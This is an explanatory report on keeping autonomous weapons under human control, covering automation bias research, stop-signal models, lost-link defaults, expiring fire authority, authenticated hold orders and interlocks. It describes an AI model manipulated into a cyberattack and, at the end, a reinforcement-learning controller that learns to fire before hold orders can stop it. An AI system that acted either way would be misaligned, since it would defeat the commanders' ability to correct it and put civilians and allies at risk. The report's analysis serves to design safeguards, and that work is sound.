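A person who trusts a machine too much can miss a problem because the machine did not flag it (an error of omission) or follow its wrong advice (an error of commission). Skitka, Mosier and Burdick measured both in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). They had 80 students monitor gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer aid that pointed out events and recommended responses. When the aid failed to point out an event, students using it missed the event about 41% of the time, compared with about 3% for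 students without an aid. When the aid recommended something wrong, about 65% of its users did it, although the gauges contradicted it.

*Effects of Imperfect Automation on Decision Making in a Simulated Command and Control Task* (Rovira, McGarry and Parasuraman, 2007) reports an experiment in which 18 participants had to decide quickly which friendly unit should engage which enemy target. Some aids only organised the information, while others recommended a choice. Correct aids made people faster. But when an aid that was right 80% of the time made a mistake, people did worse with one that recommended choices than with one that only organised information.

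Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, argued in *Automation Bias in Intelligent Time Critical Decision Support Systems* (2004) that a decision aid offering a single recommendation encourages a hurried operator to stop looking for evidence against it.

A more accurate machine does not solve the problem. A 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera found that people made more of these errors with a consistently accurate aid than with one whose accuracy varied. If a machine is wrong 10% of the time and its supervisor catches 60% of its mistakes, wrong decisions get through 4% of the time. If a better machine is wrong only 2% of the time, but the supervisor relaxes and catches only 10% of its mistakes, 1.8% get through. The overall result is safer, but the supervisor now prevents a wrong decision in one of every 500 decisions, down from about one in 17. A commander who sees only the lower overall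 error rate could easily believe that the supervisor is still preventing many wrong decisions.

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, studied who is most susceptible to this bias. They surveyed 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Respondents identified aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answer. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to reject its advice. People with a little more experience relied on it too much, and the effect levelled off among those who knew the most. The difficulty of the task and the description of the adviser's competence also affected the results.

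That pattern is a problem for a military that gives its crews a one-day introduction to a new system, because a little knowledge may be worse than none. The study is less informative about a crew that has ten seconds to act. The researchers expected time pressure to increase automation bias, but they based this on earlier work and did not set out to test it.

Soldiers may do better than the public. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey. The cadets, who did the same task in May 2025, were less prone to automation bias, a difference the researchers tentatively attribute to military education and exposure to AI.

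There are other possible explanations. The public answered in 2023 or earlier, before most people had spent much time with chatbots and seen them make mistakes. The cadets were all American volunteers, 45% of those the course director invited, whereas the public sample came from nine countries. The cadets were also taking a 12-minute survey for a little course credit, so their answers may not predict how a tired operator would behave on a night watch.

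Kahn and colleagues rightly point out that rejecting good advice can be as harmful as accepting bad advice. Their example is Iran Air 655, although Aegis gave the crew of *Vincennes* the aircraft's correct altitude and transponder code but did not identify it as an airliner.

The most worrying results come from *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants briefly saw images marked as enemies or civilians, then saw one without its mark and had to remember which it was and decide whether to kill. A robot then agreed or disagreed with them at random, so its opinion contained no information. According to the researchers' university, about two-thirds of people changed their minds when the robot disagreed, and accuracy fell from about 70% to about 50%. Making the robot physically present had no effect, and making it more humanlike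 increased trust only modestly.

These participants had good reason to doubt themselves because the images went by very fast. An operator who has followed a track for ten minutes should be harder to sway. People also describe themselves as more independent than these participants were. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of AI advisers in ethical military decisions, participants often wrote that they did not trust a computer's morals, and none of those advised by a robot mentioned following it blindly. But that study collected people's stated reasons, and someone who has deferred to a machine may sincerely believe that they agreed with it. Holbrook and colleagues instead recorded whether people switched.

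### Approving, vetoing and keeping watch

Supervising an automatic weapon usually means waiting for a rare event. Norman Mackworth, a British psychologist, studied how well people do this for the Royal Air Force during the Second World War, because radar operators were missing submarines. His participants watched a pointer move round a blank dial in regular steps and had to press a key when it occasionally made a double step. They missed about 16% of the double steps in the first half-hour and about 26% in the second. They had nothing else to do, so distraction probably doesn't explain the decline.

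Control by permission should help with this, as Cowen and Williams argued. Ruff, Narayanan and Draper compared it with control by veto in *Human Interaction with Levels of Automation and Decision-Aid Fidelity* (2002). Twelve people each supervised one, two or four simulated drones that were looking for targets. The drones either did nothing without the operator, proposed an action and waited for consent, or acted unless the operator objected. Performance was clearly better when the drones waited for consent. This is weak support for a rule about weapons, because the sample was tiny and the computer's advice was right at least 95% of the time.

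Consent is also a weaker safeguard when operators misunderstand what the system is proposing to do. In *Management-by-Consent in Human-Machine Systems*, Olson and Sarter (2001) had 30 Boeing 757 pilots fly eight simulated descents. Each included a clearance with a hidden conflict, either in its goals or in how the autopilot would carry it out. The pilots often missed the conflict and let the aircraft go ahead, especially when short of time. They were most likely to miss it when the automation did more than they expected, and an improved display did not help significantly. The Patriot director who ordered launchers to ready in 2003 made a mistake of this kind, since he did not expect the system to do anything more.

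People also perform worse when they have too many decisions to make. In *Developing Operator Capacity Estimates for Supervisory Control of Autonomous Vehicles* (2007), Cummings and Guerlain asked 42 US Navy personnel to redirect simulated missiles in flight to new, urgent targets. People supervising 16 missiles did significantly worse than those supervising 8 or 12, and understood the situation less well. Performance dropped once people were busy more than about 70% of the time. A crew roster that keeps everyone fully occupied therefore leaves nobody able to deal with a surprise.

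An opinion piece in The Cipher Brief applies this concern to Ukraine, where an AI platform called Avengers can identify up to 12,000 Russian assets a week and people then validate them. The writers ask when that validation becomes a fiction. The figure is less overwhelming than it sounds. At two minutes each, 12,000 checks take 400 hours, or ten people working 40-hour weeks. Ukraine could do that if it chose to spend ten people on it, but two minutes may not be enough to do more than glance at an image. (For its Octopus interceptor drone, which shoots down other drones, Ukraine does not require approval of each intercept.)

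An operator who approves a target quickly may be applying a standard set by commanders rather than deferring to the machine. Keating (2026), in *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks*, repeats reports that Israeli personnel in Gaza often rubber-stamped the suggestions of Lavender, a targeting system that was wrong as much as 10% of the time. Kahn and colleagues think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the level of confidence that Israeli commanders had chosen to accept. If they are right, giving each operator more time would change little.

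### The race to stop

A supervisor who notices a mistake must still stop the weapon before it fires. Psychologists study this with a task in which a person presses a button as quickly as possible whenever a symbol appears. On some trials, a tone shortly after the symbol means "don't press".

Logan and Cowan explained the results with a race in *On the Ability to Inhibit Thought and Action* (1984). The symbol starts one mental process that ends in the press, and the tone starts another that ends in stopping. Whichever finishes first wins. So the person fails to stop when:

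action time < delay before the stop signal + stopping time

All three are in milliseconds (ms), and the action time and the delay both start when the symbol appears.

The same reasoning applies to a soldier who has begun to fire. The time from seeing a target to pulling the trigger averages 600 ms and follows a normal distribution (a bell curve) with a standard deviation of 100 ms. The stop signal comes at 300 ms and stopping takes 250 ms, so the stop process finishes at 550 ms. About 31% of the shots go off before then, because 550 ms is half a standard deviation below the average.

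Small changes have large effects:

| Change to the example | Stop process finishes at | Shots that go off |
|---|---|---|
| None | 550 ms | 31% |
| Signal comes 100 ms earlier | 450 ms | 7% |
| Signal comes 100 ms later | 650 ms | 69% |
| Soldier takes 50 ms less to stop | 500 ms | 16% |
| Soldier fires 100 ms faster on average | 550 ms | 69% |
| Soldier fires 100 ms slower on average | 550 ms | 7% |

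A soldier who fires a tenth of a second faster leaves less time to stop the shot, though he is no worse at stopping. Armies that reward the fastest shot are therefore also training soldiers who are harder to stop.

In the model, the soldier always notices the signal. If he instead misses 10% of the signals, 38% of the shots go off rather than 31% (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.31), and faster reflexes cannot bring that figure below 10%.

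Results from simulated shooting fit the model reasonably well. In *Friendly Fire and the Sustained Attention to Response Task* (Wilson et al., 2015), participants used infrared guns against research assistants playing friends and enemies. When most of the people they met were enemies, participants fired faster and shot more friends. Those who fired fastest at enemies were also more likely to shoot a friend. The two experiments had only 7 and 13 participants, but the effect matches what the model predicts for someone in the habit of firing. An air defence crew faces a similar situation during a raid if its own aircraft start returning just after it has shot down several real missiles.

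Training can apparently improve restraint. In *Cognitive Training Can Reduce Civilian Casualties in a Simulated Shooting Environment* (2015), Biggs, Cain and Mitroff found that people who shot more civilians in a video-game simulation were worse at withholding a response they had already begun, but were not especially impulsive. After practising computer tasks that required them to hold back, participants shot fewer civilians. Nobody has shown that the benefit lasts for months or carries over to real combat, where the incentive to shoot first is much stronger.

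### From a trigger finger to a command team

A ship's crew faces the same race between firing and stopping, over a longer time. Suppose a crew takes an average of 30 seconds to launch after a hostile label, with a standard deviation of 8 seconds, and someone notices a contradiction 12 seconds after the label. If the hold-fire order needs the 14 seconds used earlier in the report, it takes effect at 26 seconds, and about 31% of the missiles again launch before it does.

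Stopping a missile launch has little else in common with the laboratory task. The laboratory tone is unmistakable and always means the same thing, but an officer who hears that a contact is climbing has to decide whether this is a reason to stop. The soldier both fires and stops himself, while in a command team the person with the doubt may be on another ship. The example also has the soldier always try to stop once he hears the signal, but a crew member's doubt may never become an order. If no order follows 20% of the time, the share of missiles that leave rises from 31% to about 45% (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.31).

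The model also treats firing and stopping as independent, which suits a task that lasts half a second. A crew with 30 seconds can slow down as soon as anyone is uneasy, before deciding whether to stop, and can put a deliberate pause into the firing sequence. A team is easier to stop than an individual in one respect, because its members can discuss the decision while it is still under way, a skill they will not learn by practising button presses.

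After *Vincennes* shot down the airliner, the US Navy set up a research programme to study how teams make decisions under stress. The programme, Tactical Decision Making Under Stress, began in 1990 and ran through most of the decade. For *Decision Making in Complex Naval Command-and-Control Environments*, Kaempf, Klein and colleagues (1996) interviewed officers about 14 incidents. The officers had put most of their effort into working out what was happening. Once they understood the situation, they usually knew what to do, and they rarely compared several options. If that is typical, asking a captain to consider alternatives to firing will have little effect, because by then he has already decided what is happening.

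Another group in the programme built a prototype display that listed the evidence for and against each possible identity of a contact, along with the assumptions behind it.

In *Adaptive Team Coordination* (1999), Entin and Serfaty trained naval teams to pass on information before anyone asked for it, and had some leaders give short, regular summaries of the situation. The trained teams performed better than untrained ones, including under high stress. Regular summaries seem particularly useful for stopping a mistake because they give everyone else something definite to contradict. Someone who knows that the jets have not all landed is more likely to speak up if the captain says aloud that they have. But these teams worked in simulators, and they were together throughout, whereas *Gettysburg* and the carrier were not.

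### Whether to override single shots

Given results like these, some people want to stop relying on the operator to catch individual mistakes. Michael Santoro, a management professor who writes on AI governance, argues for this in an essay for the Modern War Institute, a research centre at West Point.

Santoro gives the example of a white van that intelligence has loosely linked to an attack. A soldier has to judge whether it is dangerous from cues such as its movements and timing. Santoro argues that if these cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and that otherwise the soldier is guessing under stress. The usual objection that war is too unpredictable for a model applies to soldiers too, since a situation too new for a system trained on a great deal of data is probably also too new for one frightened person.

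Santoro also thinks political and military leaders should decide beforehand how to balance missed threats against wrong targets, instead of leaving that to the operator. He still wants people to set the system's limits when they design it and to watch for signs of general failure, such as a pattern of engagements that drifts from what its designers expected. But he rejects the idea that an operator who knows no more than the machine can reliably overrule it shot by shot.

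An operator's veto can stop wrong shots, but it can also let attackers through. If a weapon is about to fire 100 shots, 5 of them at the wrong target, its operator might cancel 4 of the 5 wrong shots but also 10% of the 95 right ones, or 9.5. If every cancelled right shot lets an attacker through, the veto is worth having only when a wrong shot does more than 9.5/4, or about 2.4, times as much harm as a missed attacker. If each missed attacker would kill 37 sailors, the veto would be worth having when the wrong targets were airliners carrying 290 people, but not when they were two-seat fighters.

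If the operator has no information beyond the machine's, he also cancels 10% of the wrong shots, or 0.5, and the ratio rises to 19. Switching the weapon off altogether would make sense at the same ratio, since it fires 95 right shots for every 5 wrong ones. A change to the machine's settings could do better than anything his veto adds, so Santoro is right about this operator.

The argument therefore depends on how often the people who could object have information that the weapon lacks. In naval accidents they often have had it, as the crew of *Sides* did in 1988 and the *Truman* group's lawyer did in 2024. Even an officer with the same equipment can reach a different conclusion, like the one on *Vincennes* who suggested that the aircraft might be commercial. Santoro's choice between regular cues and guesswork also leaves out regular cues that the weapon has no sensor for, such as a voice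 on the radio saying "Stop shooting at us".

Santoro's alternative also has difficulties. It takes many shots to notice a pattern. If a fault makes 10% of a system's shots wrong, there is only about a 50% chance of seeing a wrong shot in the first seven, and it takes 22 shots to reach 90%. American Patriots made only 11 engagements in the whole 2003 war. The people monitoring a weapon that fires so rarely would instead have to check whether it correctly labels flights whose identity they know. Watching for a rare fault is also the task that Mackworth's volunteers did badly. Operators would certainly need the technical help with this that Santoro wants them to have.

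Newer systems may not behave in a stable pattern that operators can watch. In *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026) reviewed 240 documented testing practices to see whether they still work for AI agents, which choose their own sources and tools and remember earlier tasks. An agent that keeps learning from its work is no longer quite the system that the testers examined. The researchers warn that this can weaken operators' understanding of the system and shorten the time they have to intervene, so an operator's presence does not prove that anyone is in control. Their review did not cover experiments on people, so it cannot show how well operators would do. The question is fairly urgent because in June 2026 the Pentagon launched Agent Network, which will use such agents to scan intelligence and present commanders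 with options.

In *We Shot the Wrong People*, Ray Ramos (2026), a former platoon leader in the US Army Rangers, defends human judgement using a mistake of his own. He recounts that in August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a firefight in the mountains of Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that the enemy was closing in, his snipers reported movement, and his machine-gun team confirmed it. He authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location, and two Rangers were wounded.

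Ramos thinks a machine that combined the sensor data and flagged contradictions might have helped him, but he does not want it to make the decision. A child crouching by a city street may be playing or planting a bomb, and he argues that telling the difference requires an understanding of intent and context that AI cannot provide, however much data it has.

The story fits his case poorly, because a trained leader on the spot, with good information and time to ask his men, still got it wrong. It better supports having an independent check than requiring that check to be human. His claim that no amount of data will ever be enough is also much stronger than he needs. It would be enough to say that nobody has yet shown a system that can do it reliably among civilians.

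The two writers disagree more about autonomous weapons on the ground than in the air. Ramos concedes that these weapons may work at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He probably concedes too much, because Flight 752 and the RAF Tornado were both flying in structured airspace when missile crews failed to identify them.

### The false report about a Chinese ship

In one recent case, a human check worked, but only just. Lillis and Cohen (2026), in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, reported for CNN that an intelligence report circulated in the US military in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. It said a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

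The report came from an analyst at US Special Operations Command. According to The Indian Express' *How an AI chatbot's false nuclear warning almost triggered US-China war*, which retells CNN's account, the analyst gave a chatbot secret intercepts and public information, including details of the ship's manifest. The chatbot misidentified the cargo, and the analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a report. Ynet's *AI error nearly led US to seize Chinese ship* notes that this gave the report the standard format that military decision-makers are used to trusting.

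According to The Maritime Executive's *AI Mistake Nearly Led U.S. Military to Board a Chinese Ship*, armed U.S. personnel had prepared to board a Chinese ship, and military aircraft were already in the air. Shortly before the operation, officials examined the intelligence more closely and found that an analyst had used a chatbot, which had misidentified the cargo. They called off the operation, and the ship continued its voyage.

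CNN's story relies on four anonymous sources, and the other outlets are repeating it. Neither the Pentagon nor the command in Hawaii that supplied the original intelligence responded to CNN's questions. CNN could not determine what the cargo was or whether the chatbot was a commercial product. One source said the report "almost started a war", but nobody had tried to board the ship, and how China would have reacted is unknown.

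Keating notes that CNN's account does not reveal how the officials discovered the error. They may have been following a routine for operations that could provoke a nuclear power, or one person may have had a doubt. The difference matters because a routine would probably catch the next false report too, but without one, officials might not happen to question it.

The officials had two advantages over an air defence crew. They could check the evidence behind the report instead of relying on the machine's output alone, and they had time to do so because a cargo ship is slow. With an aircraft a minute away, they probably would not have had time.

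Keating calls the episode a textbook example of automation bias, and the analyst's part does look like one. Jacquelyn Schneider, a Stanford researcher and former Air Force intelligence officer, told him there have always been bad intelligence officers who never ask where their data came from. AI makes it easier for them to be confident while seeing less of the source. The commanders who began the operation made the more ordinary mistake of trusting a document that looked like all the others.

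Several of CNN's sources thought younger analysts were more likely to trust AI tools without enough scrutiny. This seems to conflict with the West Point results, though those cadets were taking a survey, while analysts use the tools every day under pressure to produce reports. Officials also told CNN that there is no single set of standards for verifying the tools' output. According to Outlook India's *How A False AI Nuclear Report ‘Almost Started A War’*, one source said there was "no real guidance" on how a human in the loop would prevent civilian deaths or friendly fire when the military uses AI to choose targets.

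## Making an autonomous weapon obey a hold-fire order

The officials who called off the boarding of the Chinese ship could still reach the boarding party. But an autonomous weapon may be out of contact by the time somebody notices a mistake, because an enemy is jamming its radio or a hill is blocking the signal. Its designers therefore have to decide beforehand what it does when messages stop arriving.

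### When the link is lost

The weapon can continue its attack, hold fire until the link comes back, or give up the mission by returning or disarming itself.

Many Ukrainian drones continue an attack if the link to the pilot drops. The pilot chooses a target and marks it for the drone's camera, and the guidance software then follows it. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone pilot who now analyses lessons learned for a Ukrainian regiment, praises this feature in UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider article. He says pilots often lose the signal before impact, partly because of Russian jamming and partly because a steep dive can break a drone's satellite connection. A drone that held fire whenever its link dropped would therefore abort some attacks because its own dive had broken the connection.

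If a drone continues an attack after losing its link to the pilot, nobody can call the attack off. Suppose drones lose their links in 300 attacks, and the pilots would have cancelled 2% of them. If the drones continue, they make 6 wrong strikes. If they hold fire, they avoid those 6 but also miss 294 attacks the pilots would have let proceed. Holding fire is therefore better only if a wrong strike does more than 49 times as much harm as a missed attack.

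Now suppose the drones find their own targets, 20% of which a pilot would have rejected. Holding then prevents 60 wrong strikes and loses 240 sound ones, so the ratio falls to 4. Continuing is much easier to defend when a person chose the target moments before the link failed.

Heavier jamming does not change these ratios, but it gives commanders a stronger reason to change the setting to "continue". If the enemy can cut the link in 900 of the 1,000 attacks, a drone that holds is nearly useless.

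Holding also works only briefly, if at all, for weapons that fly. A launcher on the ground can wait for hours, but a drone can circle only until its battery runs down, and a missile cannot wait at all. Flying weapons therefore need another default, such as returning or disarming. Returning requires navigation that works under jamming, and it may lead the enemy to the launch site. Disarming makes the weapon safer for anyone who finds it, but that includes an enemy who wants to study it.

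Two recent incidents with naval drones show why disarming matters. On 5 June 2026, a Ukrainian drone caught in a pollution barrier in the Romanian port of Constanța and exploded a few hundred metres from a large oil terminal. Nobody was hurt. Ukraine's navy said that Russian jamming had cut off all control and the boat had then drifted, according to Censor.NET's *Incident involving maritime drone in Romania*. In March of that year, an American-made drone boat came ashore in northern Turkey with a live warhead, and the authorities towed it out to sea and blew it up. Yaylali (2026), in *US-made naval drone with active warhead washes up in northern Turkey*, counts it as the fifth out-of-control naval drone on Turkish shores since September 2025. That boat may have lost its link or broken down, but either way, a warhead that disarmed itself after an hour without contact would have been less dangerous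 to the people on the beach.

### Attacks without an operator link in Ukraine

The best-documented attacks by weapons that have lost contact with their operators are on targets a person had already chosen. VTC News' *Ukraine nâng cấp UAV AI, tự khoá mục tiêu* describes one near the village of Borysivka, where Russian jamming had already defeated two ordinary drones. A pilot and his navigator locked a semi-autonomous Bumblebee drone on to a warehouse. The drone lost contact with them during its dive but still hit the outer wall. A second drone filmed the attack, and the film is good evidence that a drone can finish an attack alone after its crew has chosen the target.

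A June 2026 report claimed that Ukrainian forces had tested ten autonomous drones near Chasiv Yar in about mid-2024. According to Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026), the drones cut their communications link, searched for targets with onboard AI and killed Russian soldiers without any human decision to attack. The claim comes from Alexander Kokhanovskyy, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, and the Ukrainian government has not confirmed it.

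The evidence for the killings is weak. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that human-piloted drones later found "a couple" of dead soldiers, and people concluded that the autonomous drones had killed them, according to UNIAN's *Україна провела випробування, під час якого повністю автономні дрони знищили російських військових*, which cites Ars Technica. Something else could have killed them, since soldiers were dying around Chasiv Yar all the time. Two bodies also don't show what the rest of the ten drones attacked. Kokhanovskyy presumably knows what his drones could do, but he has a commercial interest in the story. A Ukrainian commander said his pilots use only semi-autonomous systems.

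The evidence is better for a Russian drone that killed three civilians near a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Investigators found a small Nvidia computer in the wreckage, with unencrypted, still readable object-recognition software (Katola, 2026, *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three*). The wreckage had cameras but apparently no antenna for contact with an operator (Homeland Security Newswire, *When Weapons Can Learn, Humans Need to Stay in Control*). Investigators concluded that people had sent the drone to the general area and that it then chose its own target, most likely the station's propane tanks (International Business Times, *Russian Drone Guided Entirely by AI Killed Three Ukrainians*).

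The missing antenna is strong evidence that nobody was steering the drone at the end. Readable code can show which kinds of object the software could recognise. Neither proves which object the drone selected that day, which is probably why the investigators said "most likely". The investigators also work for the country the drone attacked. But if the drone had no antenna, no hold-fire order could have reached it after launch, however it picked its target.

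### Limits on place, time and target

Commanders can load limits into a weapon before launch so that it stays restricted even when they cannot contact it. Just before firing, the weapon checks that the target is inside a permitted area, that the time is within a permitted period, and that its software has classified the target as a permitted type. If any check fails, it does not fire.

A smaller search area reduces the number of mistakes. Suppose there is one civilian vehicle per square kilometre and the software mistakes 1% of them for military vehicles. A weapon that searches 160 square kilometres, about the area the Low-Cost Autonomous Attack System could cover, will misidentify 1.6 civilian vehicles on average, while one that searches 10 square kilometres will misidentify 0.1. On a road with steady traffic, halving the permitted time halves the number of vehicles that pass.

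Each limit can fail. An enemy who transmits false satellite navigation signals can shift the area without the weapon's commander noticing. A friendly patrol can walk into the area after launch. The limit on target type relies on the same recognition software that makes the mistakes. Even correct recognition may not help, because a propane tank looks the same beside a barracks as at a petrol station.

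The time limit is the most dependable because it needs only a clock. It is especially valuable on long flights. An expert interviewed in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication* warns that a drone flying 200 kilometres by itself could develop a fault on the way and endanger friendly forces or civilians.

### Authority that runs out

A time limit can be much shorter if the commander is able to renew it. The weapon then works like this:

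1. It launches with authority to fire for 20 seconds.
2. The command post sends a renewal every 5 seconds, and each one that arrives resets the timer to 20.
3. The weapon checks the timer at the moment of firing. If the time has run out, it does not fire.
4. To stop the weapon, the commander sends a hold order, which sets the timer to zero, and also stops sending renewals.

The commander also stops renewing the weapon's authority to fire, in case the hold order does not get through. Under an ordinary veto, the weapon can still fire if jamming blocks the hold order. With expiring authority, the same jamming also blocks the renewals, so the weapon loses its authority within 20 seconds. Iran had a similar rule that the crew that shot down Flight 752 should hold fire if it heard nothing from command, but the operator could break it. A timer in the firing circuit does not depend on anyone's obedience.

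The length of the authority is a compromise. The table assumes a renewal every 5 seconds and jamming that blocks half or nine-tenths of them at random:

| Authority lasts | Chance it has lapsed, half blocked | Chance it has lapsed, nine-tenths blocked | Longest the weapon can fire after renewals stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 s | 25% | 81% | 10 s |
| 20 s | 6% | 66% | 20 s |
| 60 s | 0.02% | 28% | 60 s |

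If each authorization to fire lasts a minute, moderate jamming will rarely interrupt it, but the weapon may keep firing for a minute if a hold order can't get through. Real jamming often blocks every message for a while, so longer authorizations help less than one would expect from the table. None of these settings would stop a missile already in flight unless the missile can take instructions or checks the timer itself.

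The obvious way for an enemy to stop the weapon is to jam it until its authority lapses. The weapon's own side can also defeat the safeguard by letting a computer send the renewals, so that the weapon keeps its authority even if the commander has left the room. Commanders could be required to press a button for each renewal, much as train drivers must hold a handle to keep the train moving. But nobody can do that thoughtfully every 5 seconds for hours, or for fifty weapons at once. It would be more realistic to renew every few minutes while the weapons approach, and every few seconds only when they are close enough to fire.

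Burak Oktenli, a researcher on the governance of autonomous systems, proposes something similar in an essay for the Modern War Institute. Before any high-stakes action, the system would pause for a fixed time and abort unless authorisation arrived. He would let it gather data or change position by itself, but require a person to approve a strike near protected civilian infrastructure. This puts human effort where it is most useful. However, the weapon has to detect the infrastructure, and it may be using the same sensors that misidentified the target. A map of protected sites would help with hospitals but not with ambulances, which move. The essay includes no test results.

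### Proving that a stop order is genuine

An enemy who can transmit to the weapon could also stop it with a false hold order. To prevent this, the command post and the weapon share a secret key. The command post uses the key, the text of the order and a running number to calculate a short code, then sends the code with the order and the number. The weapon repeats the calculation and obeys only if the codes match and the number is new, so an enemy cannot forge an order or replay an old one. The calculation takes far less than a second.

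The weapon could reject a genuine hold-fire order. For example, an ally with an out-of-date authentication key could recognise its own aircraft on the screen but be unable to stop the weapon from firing at it. The Patriot battery that shot down the RAF Tornado was similarly missing identification friend or foe (IFF) codes.

Designers can make such a failure less likely by giving out stop keys more widely than firing keys. Every allied ship and battery could hold a key that stops weapons but cannot start them. An enemy who captured one could interrupt an attack but not order one, and commanders could then cancel the key. Authentication does not prevent jamming, so designers also need to use expiring authority.

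### An interlock outside the targeting software

These checks are no use if a fault in the targeting software can skip them, so engineers can put them in an interlock, a separate device that blocks firing unless set conditions are met. When the targeting software sends a request to fire, the interlock reads its own clock, its own position receiver and the authority timer, and closes the firing circuit only if the conditions are met. The key-operated switch that disables an Aegis ship's launchers is a simple manual interlock.

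Oktenli bases the argument for keeping the safeguard separate from the AI model on a cyberattack that an AI developer disclosed in November 2025. The attackers persuaded an AI model that it was taking part in an authorised defensive exercise, and it then did most of the work of breaking into about thirty organisations. A safeguard inside the model can fail in the same way as the model. The comparison is closest for weapons that use similar AI to interpret orders. An enemy can't persuade an image classifier with words but can fool it with camouflage. A separate interlock would at least keep the resulting shot within the permitted area and time.

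Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), in *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, tested a separate control layer on simulated robots. Across 1,000 randomised trials, it intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. It was less effective when conditions changed after an action had begun. In those cases, the robots continued unsafely 22.2% of the time with the layer and every time without it. Methods that only checked actions beforehand blocked unauthorised ones equally well but detected nothing once an action had begun.

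The robots were not weapons, and letting through one unauthorised action in 26 would be far too high a failure rate for a missile launcher. A simple interlock with a clock and a switch should do better, because it has much less to interpret. But the difference between the two results probably applies to weapons too. A device can more easily check for permission before firing than detect that an attack in progress has become a mistake.

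Interlocks fail in two main ways. They can block a shot that the crew need, as the Sea Sparrow restrictions might have done in an attack. They also allow any mistaken shot that meets their conditions. An interlock would have allowed the *Gettysburg* to fire on the two Super Hornets, since the ship's captain had the authority to shoot and believed that the jets were missiles.

### The drone boat that started its engine

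An accident in California shows the value of a physical block. On 23 June 2025, during a US Navy test, a support boat was towing an uncrewed boat out of Channel Islands Harbor when the uncrewed boat's engine started. The uncrewed boat accelerated past the support boat and capsized it. Rescuers pulled the captain from the water, and he declined medical attention.

The Navy preliminarily found that the boat had received an "inadvertent command that turned the engine on", according to DefenseScoop's *Navy experiment cut short after unmanned vessel flipped a support boat*. The Navy did not answer when asked whether the command came from a person or a technical fault. The Maritime Executive later reported in *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) that a human participant had sent it, but cited no new source.

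Reuters reported a different explanation, which appears in TRT World's *US Navy's drone fleet project, aimed to counter China*. An anonymous person with direct knowledge blamed a combination of human error and software failures, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomous software. That person was describing both this accident and one the following month, in which a drone boat ran over another that had stalled, so the explanation may fit one accident better than the other. The established cause of the June accident is the unintended command, but who or what sent it is still not public.

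The difference matters when choosing a remedy. Authentication would have stopped a command from an outsider, but not one from an authorised operator who pressed the wrong button or one from the boat's own software. Disconnecting the engine before the tow would have worked in every case. A stop order would have been less reliable, because someone would have had to send it in the few seconds before the towline pulled the support boat over.

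### Orders written in advance

Interlocks enforce limits but do not help anyone choose them. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) proposes that commanders set the limits in an "advance control directive", modelled on the documents in which patients say what treatment they want if they later become unable to decide. While there is still time to think and consult, the commander decides what a weapon may do during a later period when nobody will be able to intervene.

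A team of commanders, lawyers, engineers and simulation experts first plays through scenarios with the weapon. They slow down fast engagements so that they can examine each decision, and speed up long, uneventful patrols so that people stay attentive. They then write a directive that covers:

- what the weapon can do and where it is vulnerable;
- the missions, terrain and weather for which they authorise it;
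- the commander's goals and attitude to risk;
- who is responsible for each function, including what the manufacturer designed;
- safety procedures, recovery of a damaged weapon, and the records it must keep.

The commander signs the directive. During the mission, the weapon compares its sensor data with the scenarios in the directive and acts within the limits they set. It delivers its records when contact resumes.

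The directive keeps everyone from assuming that somebody else decided what the weapon would do. Its most useful part for hold-fire control would be a list of events that cancel the authority to fire, like the one suggested earlier for standing orders. Planners could then build into the interlock the events that a device can check, such as the weapon losing track of its position.

Like any standing order, it fails when something happens that the planners did not foresee, as with the Gazelle off East Falkland. A human subordinate may notice that an order no longer makes sense. Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026), in a chapter also called *Meaningful Human Command*, want commanders to set intent, constraints and acceptable risk for machines, as they do for people, rather than control every action. But they judge that several principles of this command style apply to machines only in some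 contexts.

The medical comparison is also limited because a patient accepts risks to their own body, while the people near a weapon's target have not agreed to any. A signed directive can therefore establish who is responsible for an attack, but not that the attack is acceptable, and Devitt does not claim otherwise. She leaves the legal and ethical limits to each deployment, and notes that Australia, her case study, has not committed to the idea.

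### What a trained controller learns from hold orders

The weapon described so far follows rules that people wrote. Engineers can also train a controller by reinforcement learning, in which the software tries actions in simulation, receives points for them and gradually comes to favor the actions that score well. If hold orders lower its score, the controller may learn to fire before they arrive.

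Suppose a hit earns 10 points and a cancelled shot earns nothing. The controller has a target and can fire now or wait a few seconds. If it waits, a hold order will cancel the shot with probability 0.4. Waiting is therefore worth 0.6 × 10 = 6 points on average, while firing at once is worth 10. Training will favour firing early, although nobody intended it and the controller has no concept of disobedience.

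The designers can subtract a penalty, *c*, whenever the controller fires at a target for which a hold order would have come. Firing early is then worth 10 − 0.4*c*:

| Penalty | Firing early | Waiting | What training favours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 6 | Firing early |
| 5 | 8 | 6 | Firing early |
| 10 | 6 | 6 | Neither |
| 20 | 2 | 6 | Waiting |

The penalty for firing during a hold order must be greater than 10, the reward for a hit, however common hold orders are. With a smaller penalty, the controller would still gain reward by firing and hitting the target.

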